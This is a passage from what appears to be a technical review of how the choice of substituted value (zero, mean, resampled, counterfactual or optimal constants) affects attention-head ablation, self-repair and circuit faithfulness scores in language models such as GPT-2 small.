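Hypothesis-based values take a lot of work because a researcher has to understand a head before choosing one. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson classify Singh and colleagues' prescribed patterns as task-specific and object that it is usually unclear how to extend such methods to other tasks. Prescribing patterns for thousands of heads would require a separate hypothesis for each, whereas a researcher can zero them all with the same line of code.

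Simple removal remains common in recent work. In their review of methods for intervening on attention heads, Kadem and Zheng describe zero ablation, mean ablation and learned pruning, and say that all the variants share the principle of removing a head and measuring what changes. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also uses knockout, but it blocks the whole output of an attention or MLP module instead of chosen connections between tokens. It finds that, at the last token of a fact's subject, early attention modules contribute more to recall than MLPs do in models based on Qwen, a family of open-weight language models. This comparison neither requires nor produces a hypothesis about what the heads in those modules attend to.

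## Comparisons of values on single heads

Researchers who screen every head in a model usually pick one of the simple values, so it helps to know how much that choice changes the results. An experimenter can measure this effect by changing only the substituted value and keeping the component, task and metric fixed. Most experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and use small models such as GPT-2. Later work adds a test on reasoning models and an audit of ablation code.

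### Six values on one task

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts. They did this with six substituted values and scored each by the loss relative to the intact model's predictions. For counterfactual ablation, they paired each prompt with one containing random names, none repeated. They also tried the mean over these contrast prompts, which is close to what Wang and colleagues had used.

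| Substituted value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over contrast prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation causes nine times as much loss as the optimal constant, resampling 5.6 times as much, and the mean about three times as much. All four values remove the same information, so the excess is spoofing. If the median component's loss under zero ablation is 0.9, 0.8 of it comes from using zero instead of the optimal constant.

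The factor for resampling is larger than in the earlier squared-error example, where random draws exactly doubled the smallest possible loss. The inserted values evidently do more harm in GPT-2 small, although part of the difference may come from the loss function.

An inflated loss would be fairly harmless if every head's loss were inflated by the same factor, because the ranking of the heads would not change. Suppose three heads have optimal-ablation losses of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, and zero-ablation losses of 0.81, 0.54 and 0.27. A researcher choosing which head to study first would pick the same one under either method. But a researcher keeping every head with a loss above 0.1 would keep all three under zero ablation and none under optimal ablation. If the zero-ablation losses were instead 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the ranking would reverse, and the first researcher would also start with the wrong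 head.

Zero ablation has a rank correlation of only 0.590 with counterfactual ablation, so the two order the components quite differently, and the inflation from zeroing must vary a lot between components. This is expected if zeroing removes offsets, since some components have large offsets and others have almost none. Mean and resampling ablation differ by nearly a factor of two in typical loss, but their rankings agree with that of counterfactual ablation about equally well. For ranking components on this task, avoiding zero ablation matters much more than choosing between mean and resampling ablation.

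The two kinds of mean also give similar results. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI prompts because that would preserve the repetition, but changing the reference set only moves the correlation from 0.825 to 0.833. A summary over all components can hide a large change in a few heads, so the reference set may still matter for the induction heads.

The correlations are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good benchmark. Li and Janson chose it because they considered it the best earlier measure of deletion and their own method has the same aim. The agreement of 0.907 is therefore evidence that the two methods measure similar things, but not that either is correct. For the median component, counterfactual ablation also causes slightly more loss than the optimal constant, even though its substituted values can retain some information about the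 prompt. If it only deleted information, it should cause no more loss than the constant, so even contrast prompts with neutral names probably insert something misleading.

### Noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda had already found in 2023 that results can depend on how an experimenter corrupts a prompt. They compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones and so produces an ordinary contrast prompt.

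Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise and concluded that MLP layers in the early and middle part of the model are mainly responsible for recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted the subject of each prompt, either with noise or by replacing its tokens. They then restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token, and moved this window through the model. The restored performance peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly peaked there with token replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

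Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement concentrated the effect more than noise did.

They then looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They corrupted only the second mention of the subject, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right answer as the metric, the two methods detected these heads:

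| Heads in the known circuit | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token heads (2) | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads (2) | 1 | 1 |

Each method finds six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differ, as they also do under the other metrics. Neither method comes close to recovering the circuit, which Wang and colleagues found with more targeted patching and a lot of manual inspection.

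The noise experiments also gave the wrong sign for head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps with the task on clean prompts but appeared to hurt performance under noise. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention to the first mention of the subject largely disappeared in the noised run. They suggest that noise affects first-layer heads most because they read the noised embeddings directly. Token replacement did not reverse the head's sign, and it left the name movers working normally. On clean prompts, the name movers give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58, and in the contrast run they do the same for the name that takes that role.

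Both methods restore the head's own clean value and differ only in the run around it. A head can look unimportant or harmful if the later heads that receive its output are damaged, even when its own value is ordinary.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement for this reason, and their advice still seems right where a suitable replacement exists. But results can differ between ordinary contrast prompts, as they did for the two IOI contrasts in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

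### The most common value of a neuron

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to another constant, its most common value. By "neuron" they mean one coordinate of a head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the output projection. To find the most common value, they sort the neuron's values over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin.

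They reason that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and departs from that value when a relevant feature appears. Substituting the default should therefore disturb later layers least. For most of the neurons they plotted, the default is close to zero and the distribution of values is roughly symmetric, so zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide. A minority peak elsewhere, and some have two peaks.

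They tested the idea by ablating randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none remained intact. With half of the neurons ablated, the accuracy of the model's first choice was as follows (in percent, averaged over three random selections):

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Values from other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (predicts the next token) | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
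| RoBERTa Large (fills in masked tokens) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT (classifies images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The three constants are within four points of each other in every model. In the image model, the differences between them are smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons to remove. The ranking is not stable either. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, values from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the constants.

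Pochinkov and colleagues took the values in the last column from random characters, random tokens, text generated by another model, or random pixels. Most researchers take them from other examples in the dataset, so the column's poor results are not a fair test of resample ablation as it is usually done. Realistic inputs didn't reliably help, though. In Mistral, generated text did the most damage of the three text sources. This may be a form of spoofing, in which fluent text inserts a coherent but false context, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes.

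The peak might do slightly better than the mean because it gives exactly the right output more often. In the earlier example, a component is usually 3 and otherwise 1, and the network outputs its square. If the component is 3 on 90% of inputs, substituting the peak, 3, gives exactly the right output on all of those inputs, while substituting the mean, 2.8, never does. Yet the average squared error is 6.40 for the peak and 5.89 for the mean, because the peak is badly wrong on the remaining inputs. The peak would therefore score better on a metric that counts right answers, but might not on one that penalises large errors. If 1 and 3 are equally common, there are two peaks, and either gives an average squared error of 32, which is twice the minimum and no better than resampling.

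These experiments ablate thousands of neurons at once, so they provide little evidence about the importance of any one head. They suggest that the gap between constants is often small for a typical neuron and comes mainly from the minority whose values do not centre on zero. This is compatible with the large effect of zero ablation in Li and Janson's results, because a head contains many neurons and an offset in a few of them could change its measured importance.

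### Heads in reasoning models

More recent work extends the question to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become active when further training turns a language model into a reasoning model. They then removed groups of five to ten heads and tested the model on mathematics and science problems.

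Park and colleagues first considered mean ablation. Their pilot used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the solutions of a larger one, and problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. They compared five heads from the reasoning model's circuit with five from the circuit of the model it was built on. Replacing either group's activations with their means reduced the score from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation barely separated the groups, so they used zero ablation for the main experiments.

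They also had a practical reason. For IOI, a researcher can average over sentences that share a template, where each position has a clear counterpart in the other sentences. Solutions to mathematics problems differ in length and content. The same position may fall in the middle of a calculation in one solution and in a final check in another, so a mean over that position is hard to interpret.

The two groups may have been equally important, so the mean's failure to separate them is not in itself evidence against using it. A method that scores the groups differently is more useful only if the difference reflects what the heads do, and zero ablation could produce a difference simply because one group has larger offsets.

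The main results for the same model don't settle this:

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.0 | 66.2 |
| reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 |
| base-model heads | 30.0 | 53.0 |
| heads from a general-knowledge circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the AMC, zeroing the base-model heads did more harm than zeroing the reasoning heads. On the AIME, a harder competition, only zeroing the reasoning heads changed the score, but the change was about one problem out of 30. Zeroing the third group reduced every score to zero, including those on science questions. These heads may support something that any fluent text requires, or the later layers may depend on their average output. Replacing their output with its mean would help distinguish the two explanations. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to at least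 50.0.

Park and colleagues describe zeroing as an "intentionally aggressive removal test" and treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when nothing replaces them. They leave resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work.

The same study contains a second comparison of values, though its purpose was different. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Park and colleagues took heads that were active only without it, and either set their outputs to zero or halved them:

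| Output of the chosen heads | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |
| zero | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |

Halving the heads' output gave a score between the other two only on MATH, though it would do so on every benchmark if performance changed steadily as the output shrank. On AIME 2024, zeroing the heads helped and halving them hurt. Some of this irregularity is probably noise, because the scores come from sampled answers to fairly few problems. But the results don't support the assumption that a milder intervention has the same effect, only smaller.

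### Where the value is written

Two researchers can use the same head, task, metric and substituted value and still run different experiments. Huang (2026) found an example while auditing existing code for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small, described in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*.

The software places the heads' weighted sums side by side in one long vector, where each head has its own slice. It then multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get the attention block's contribution to the residual stream, in which every coordinate can contain a contribution from every head. The audited code's error was to zero a slice after this multiplication, as if the slice still belonged to a single head.

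A block with two heads of one number each shows the difference. Let the heads produce $r_1 = 3$ and $r_2 = 1$, and let the block's output be

$$(r_1 + 2r_2,\; r_1 - r_2) = (5, 2).$$

Setting $r_1$ to zero gives $(2, -1)$, which is what the block would write without the first head. Zeroing the first coordinate of the output instead gives $(0, 2)$, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

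Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in which the model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang measured the effect of each ablation as the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads with the largest effects in one version was among the top five in the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

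Zero and counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.590 in Li and Janson's experiment, while Huang's two versions of zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.110. The studies use different tasks, but writing zero in the wrong place by mistake can change a ranking at least as much as deliberately changing the value. A head-level result is hard to assess unless the researcher says where in the block the intervention took place.

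This problem affects any substituted value. If the slice after the projection mixes all heads, a mean or resampled value written there mixes them too. A correct zero ablation can act on either side of the projection, because zeroing a head's weighted sum before the matrix gives the same output as subtracting that head's contribution afterwards. The audited code went wrong because it treated a slice of the summed output as one head's contribution.

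Huang then checked whether the results held up, using only the corrected version. The heads ranked in almost the same order on two separate halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). On the half not used to select them, the top five heads had an average effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random groups of five. So these heads have a real and repeatable effect on this task.

It is less clear that the effect has to do with copying. When Huang compared it with the effect on arithmetic prompts, the advantage over random heads was weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers. Head 5.5, a known induction head, is not among the five, although the task is a simple case of induction. The effect may arise because zeroing an early head disturbs the input to every later layer, whatever the head does. Huang suggests checking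 for this with mean ablation or resampling but did not do so.

Good repeatability would not have exposed the original error either, because an ablation can remove the wrong thing consistently. The study's software checks are a more direct safeguard. They confirm that the intervention zeroes exactly one head's slice before the projection and leaves every other slice unchanged.

Much of this would not have shown up in accuracy. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation can lower its confidence a lot before any answer changes. It gets none of the arithmetic prompts right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy there. The log-probability still varies in both cases.

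### Later components that compensate

Every measurement so far includes the reaction of the rest of the network. When an experimenter ablates a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, the logit often falls by less than 0.5, because later components partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

The first clear case of this compensation was the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that they arose because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found, over 1,209 prompts about facts, that a model trained without dropout also compensated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

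Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation. At layer 23 of 32, where the match was closest, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. But it did not restore the output completely, and past layer 13 the compensation was on average smaller than the effect it replaced.

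Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as what its output contributes to the right token's logit without going through any later component. If $\Delta D$ is the change in this direct effect under ablation, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D.$$

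Suppose an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, so $\Delta D = -0.5$, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

They found such repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes hardly compensated for the ablation and sometimes compensated so much that the model performed better than before. An average such as "60% repaired" would therefore describe few individual cases.

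### What produces the repair

Rushing and Nanda give reasons to doubt that the backup name movers exist to replace other heads, despite what the name "backup" suggests. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names while the rest of the model is intact. When they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names in the IOI task too.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that the residual stream carries a signal that a name is needed. The name movers respond first and cancel the signal, so the later backup heads have nothing to respond to. If an experimenter removes the name movers' output, the signal remains and the backup heads respond to it. This would also help explain the negative interaction effect of head 9.9. The idea cannot describe every part of the network, because induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have such backups.

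Self-repair can also occur when removing one component weakens another that opposes it. Suppose that an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a combined contribution of 0.3. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A researcher would measure a self-repair of 0.7, although no component has taken over the first one's work. Head 10.7, which suppresses copying, similarly subtracts less when the name movers write less of a name into the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda traced similar behaviour to individual MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron often made up for a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ from one prompt to another.

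The last mechanism is the normalisation before the logits. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Suppose that the ablated head is in the last layer and that no other component can react. If the ablation changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$, the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta D),$$

where the logit and $\Delta D$ use the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

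$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1, and the first term enlarges everything that the other components have contributed to the logit. For a logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5, even small changes of scale have a visible result:

| $S/S'$ | Change in the logit | Measured self-repair |
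|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.06 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

A 6% change can make a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, with resampled values, this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this estimate as rough because the ratios for individual tokens are so erratic that they had to cap them at 0 and 100%.

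The formula also holds when the metric is a logit difference, but the first term usually adds less because the difference tends to be smaller than the logit itself. With the average IOI difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.07 through this term, compared with 0.20 for a logit of 10.

### How far the repair depends on the value

Wang and colleagues observed self-repair with mean ablation, and both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda observed it with resampling, so its existence does not depend on one choice of value. But the measured amount of self-repair can depend on the value, and the normalisation effect is the clearest evidence of this.

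Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with three different values. They looked at the 2% of tokens for which the head had the largest direct effect, and recorded how often the ablation made the scale smaller:

| Substituted value | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Resample | 90.66% |

When a head strongly supports the right token, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Zero ablation puts nothing back, while a resampled vector can still add some length, though it usually points in a less helpful direction. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head supported that token. No attention or MLP layer comes after that head in this model, so normalisation is the only possible cause. Rushing and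 Nanda picked these two heads because both show the effect well, and they add that zeroing a head is not always so disruptive.

An experimenter can remove this part of the repair by holding the scale at its original value during the ablated run. Rushing and Nanda suggest either this or avoiding zero ablation. If the repair disappears when the scale is fixed, it came from normalisation and is not evidence about spare heads.

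Their comparison of values covers only normalisation, so it doesn't show how the backup heads would respond to each value. If their account of the signal is right, the responses should differ. A name mover's output on another IOI prompt still contains a name, and perhaps also the signal that the copying is done. Writing that output into the residual stream could keep the backup heads inactive while pushing the model towards the wrong name. Replacing the output with zero removes both the name and the signal, so the backup heads should respond more. The name mover's measured importance would then be higher under resampling than under zero, even though neither value preserves its contribution to the right answer. Recording the backup heads' direct effects under each value would test this.

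A suppressing head's behavior should also depend on the substituted value. If the resampled output contains "Alice", head 10.7 may attend to that name and lower its logit, which would undo some of the spoofing. If the value is a constant that contains no particular name, the head would have nothing to suppress. Since the optimal constant can trigger backup mechanisms, its low losses in the IOI comparison may partly reflect compensation that other values don't trigger.

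Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic that important heads can be found despite self-repair. A few heads have much larger effects than the rest, so they usually still look important even when self-repair hides a substantial fraction of their effect. Heads near the boundary between important and unimportant are easier to misclassify, especially if later components compensate for some and not for others. For those heads, it helps to report the direct effect in the intact run next to the effect of the ablation.

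## How the value changes which circuit is found and how well it scores

Researchers usually rank single heads to help find a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a task. They then test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains. For the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, this means replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads in the same run.

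Small errors in the substituted value can add up to a large one. Suppose an unsuitable value lowers the logit difference by 0.02 per head, which would be hard to notice in an experiment on one head. If these reductions add, replacing 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 2.36, about two-thirds of the model's average of 3.56. But the reductions may not simply add, because replaced components interact.

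### Interactions between replaced components

Let $Y(S)$ be the output metric on the clean prompt when the components in the set $S$ have their contrast values, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the undisturbed output. For two components $A$ and $B$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the effect of replacing both as

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B),$$

where the NIE is the noising effect of a single component and the cross-interaction is

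$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\varnothing).$$

Suppose two heads both have the value 3 and the output is the larger of the two. Setting either head to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 3, but setting both to 0 lowers the output by 3. The cross-interaction is therefore +3. If the output is instead the smaller of the two values, setting either head to 0 lowers it by 3, and setting both to 0 lowers it no further, so the cross-interaction is −3. Substituting 2 instead of 0 shrinks the cross-interactions to +1 and −1 but doesn't change their signs, which depend on how the two heads combine to produce the output.

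For a set $C$ of any size, the theorem is

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T),$$

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R).$$

To prove this, we apply the definition of xINT to single components as well, which gives their NIEs, and sum the results over every non-empty $T$. The output $Y(R)$ then appears once for each $T$ that contains $R$, with a sign that alternates with the number of components $T$ adds to $R$. If $k$ components of $C$ lie outside a non-empty $R$, the signs add up to $(1-1)^k$. This is zero unless $R = C$, so only $Y(C)$ and $Y(\varnothing)$ remain.

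A set of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ cross-interactions. For 118 heads, this is more than $10^{35}$, which is too many to measure. The theorem assumes contrast values, but its algebra uses only the outputs, so the theorem also holds for zero or mean ablation, with the corresponding single-component effects in place of the NIEs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between the IOI circuit and the rest of the heads on 1,000 prompts, using contrast prompts with unrelated names:

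| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| the other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head does less damage than replacing the circuit alone, both overall and on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The effects of replacing each group separately add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction between the groups is about −2.5. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but they push it towards the wrong name once the circuit has been replaced, and replacing them too then raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

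The fall of 3.68 is roughly the whole of the model's usual preference for the correct name. Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all of them write contrast values, the last position receives nothing about the names in the clean prompt. The model should then have no preference between "John" and "Mary" on average. The fall of 4.75 is larger than the usual preference, so the model ends up favouring the wrong name. A researcher who used this fall to measure the circuit's contribution would credit the circuit with more than the model's entire performance.

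Smaller groups show where such interactions come from. Replacing S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and replacing induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.08, but replacing both lowers it by only 1.79, less than the sum of 2.29. Head 8.6 depends on information that head 5.5 helps to supply, so adding their separate effects counts some of the damage twice. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition or prepares for it.

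Replacing the three name movers raises the effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and changes backup head 11.2 from hurting the task to helping it. A search that scores heads one at a time in the intact model could easily miss both. However, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are replaced, so a head's label doesn't reliably predict how it interacts with other heads.

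### The reference prompts for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with the means described earlier, taken over prompts with unrelated names. According to Miller and colleagues, the mean for each token position in each sentence template came from about seven prompts.

Besides the grammar, these means preserve other things that a template's prompts share, such as the positions of the names and the fact that a name should come next. The 118 heads outside the circuit can still supply this shared information while they are ablated, so the circuit doesn't need the heads that establish that the next word is a name. Their absence wouldn't show up in the logit difference either, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

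With this method, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. This score supports the claim that these heads choose between two names when the rest of the model has already computed that a name should come next, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit could produce the whole behaviour.

An average over seven prompts is also rather noisy. If the prompts are independent, its standard deviation is still about 38% of that of a single prompt's value, so the ablated heads still write traces of particular names. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score rises steadily with the number of prompts in the average. This fits their suggestion, discussed earlier, that a mean over few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

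The measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply a lower score for the same 26 heads. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which leaves about 60% of an average of 3.6. They used individual contrast prompts instead of means and, unlike Wang and colleagues, didn't restrict the circuit heads to particular token positions. Either difference could explain the lower score.

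### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same experimental choices. Besides the substituted value, an experimenter must choose how finely to divide the model (for example, into heads or neurons), which token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only the connection (edge) that carries it to one later component. The experimenter must also choose between noising and denoising, and whether to intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it.

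They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. With $Y_{\text{circuit}}$ for the logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}}{Y_{\text{model}}}.$$

It changed as follows:

| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| ablate connections instead of whole components | much higher |
| resample from the unrelated-name prompts instead of taking their mean | lower |
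| ignore the token positions specified for the circuit | lower |
| use prompts in which the repeated name comes first instead of second | higher |
| compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | much higher |

The last change only reorders the arithmetic, so it requires no new experiment. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' separate percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Prompts on which the intact model's logit difference is near zero can dominate this second kind of average, and Miller and colleagues found individual scores of tens of thousands of percent.

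Even without the outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model on average because scores far above 100% offset scores below zero. Such a circuit would poorly describe what the model does on any one prompt, and the average would not show this, whichever value the experimenter used.

They were especially concerned about the version that ablates connections at specific token positions, because it most closely matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Its median score was well above 100%, so removing the rest of the network improved the logit difference on a typical prompt. If Wang and colleagues had seen this result, they might have looked for missing parts that work against the right answer.

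Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between mean and resample ablation when they ablated whole components, but not when they ablated connections. This does not show that the value matters only for whole components, because the effects could be equally large in both tests, with more variation between prompts in one of them. Showing that the effects differ would require testing the difference between them directly.

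Two other circuits were sensitive to the value. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the published circuit scored much better with mean values than with values from another prompt. The original researchers had used values from another prompt but ablated whole components. If they had ablated connections instead, they could have become more or less confident in their circuit, depending on the value.

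The difference was larger for the sports task described earlier, where resampling reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0%, the same as the fully ablated model's. This low score doesn't refute the original study's conclusion, because the study was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues claim that the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from ACDC, an automatic search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC starts with all connections in the model and works backwards from the output. It ablates each connection in turn and removes it permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.

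Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on small transformers compiled with Tracr. One of these models computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to its attention head carries only the position of each token. These positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and ACDC can remove the connection. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so a search with zeros has to keep the connection.

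The reference circuit used by Conmy and colleagues contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but their search method, ACDC, used values from other prompts. ACDC therefore appeared to make mistakes when it correctly removed connections that were unnecessary with those values. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the search, ACDC recovered it perfectly in both of the compiled models they studied. So did two other search methods, which they had adapted to work on connections.

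This example supports the claim well because both circuits are accurate but describe different things. The larger one includes the part that supplies position information, while the smaller one relies on receiving that information from outside. A researcher who calls either one "the circuit" without specifying the ablation leaves out what information the circuit is given.

The claim doesn't explain every difference between scores. Mean and resample ablation over the same unrelated-name prompts preserve the same information, yet they gave the IOI circuit different scores because later layers respond differently to an average than to one particular set of names. Some of the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found therefore comes from how the task is defined, but some is a side effect of the inserted values. Describing all of it as a choice of task would make these side effects seem harmless.

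### Searching with different values

Li and Janson searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with optimal, counterfactual, mean and resample ablation. They needed a different algorithm from ACDC because the best constants for optimal ablation depend on which connections remain in the circuit. ACDC would have to refit those constants for every candidate circuit, which would take far too much computation.

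Their method, uniform gradient sampling, gives each connection a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The later component then receives

$$\alpha z + (1 - \alpha)\tilde z,$$

a mixture of the original value $z$ and the substituted value $\tilde z$. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the probability that each connection belongs in the circuit. It samples coefficients on this basis and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities, with a penalty for circuits that have many connections. For optimal ablation, it adjusts the constants at the same time. Each component has one constant, which all of its ablated connections share.

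The search algorithm made a large difference. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, the new method found a circuit of 385 connections with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the intact model. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many. Differences between published circuits found with different substituted values may therefore be partly due to the search algorithm.

Li and Janson avoided this problem by using the same algorithm with each value. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the losses were as follows, calculated from the percentage differences they report:

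| Value outside the circuit | Loss of the best circuit found, relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|
| Optimal constants | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.6 |
| Resample | 8.3 |

For the median single component, the corresponding ratios were 1.1, 3.0 and 5.6. The gap between resampling and the optimal constant is larger for circuits, while the gap between the mean and the optimal constant is slightly smaller. The search finds a separate circuit for each value, so it can keep the components whose replacement would do the most harm. This may be why the gap doesn't grow for every value, even though the experimenter replaces many more components.

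How much behaviour a small circuit appears to explain depends heavily on these losses. A researcher with a fixed limit on the loss would accept a much smaller circuit when substituting optimal constants than when substituting resampled values. The difference in size wouldn't show that the model spreads the task across more components in one case than in the other.

Li and Janson also compared the circuits from the search with circuits researchers had found by hand for IOI and the greater-than task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower loss on greater-than. Under the other values, circuits with fewer connections than the manual ones had 84 to 85% lower loss on IOI and 70 to 84% lower loss on greater-than.

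Li and Janson see this as evidence for optimal ablation. The manual circuits came from careful study of the mechanism, so a good measure should rate them as nearly the best for their size. If much smaller circuits score far better, spoofing by the ablated components may be distorting the score.

The argument assumes that the manual circuits are close to correct. They may instead lack useful components, and the fitted constants may hide the gaps by supplying useful offsets in their place. Both explanations predict that the manual circuits will look better with optimal constants. To distinguish them, one could remove a component with a known role from the manual circuit and see whether the fitted constants hide the loss.

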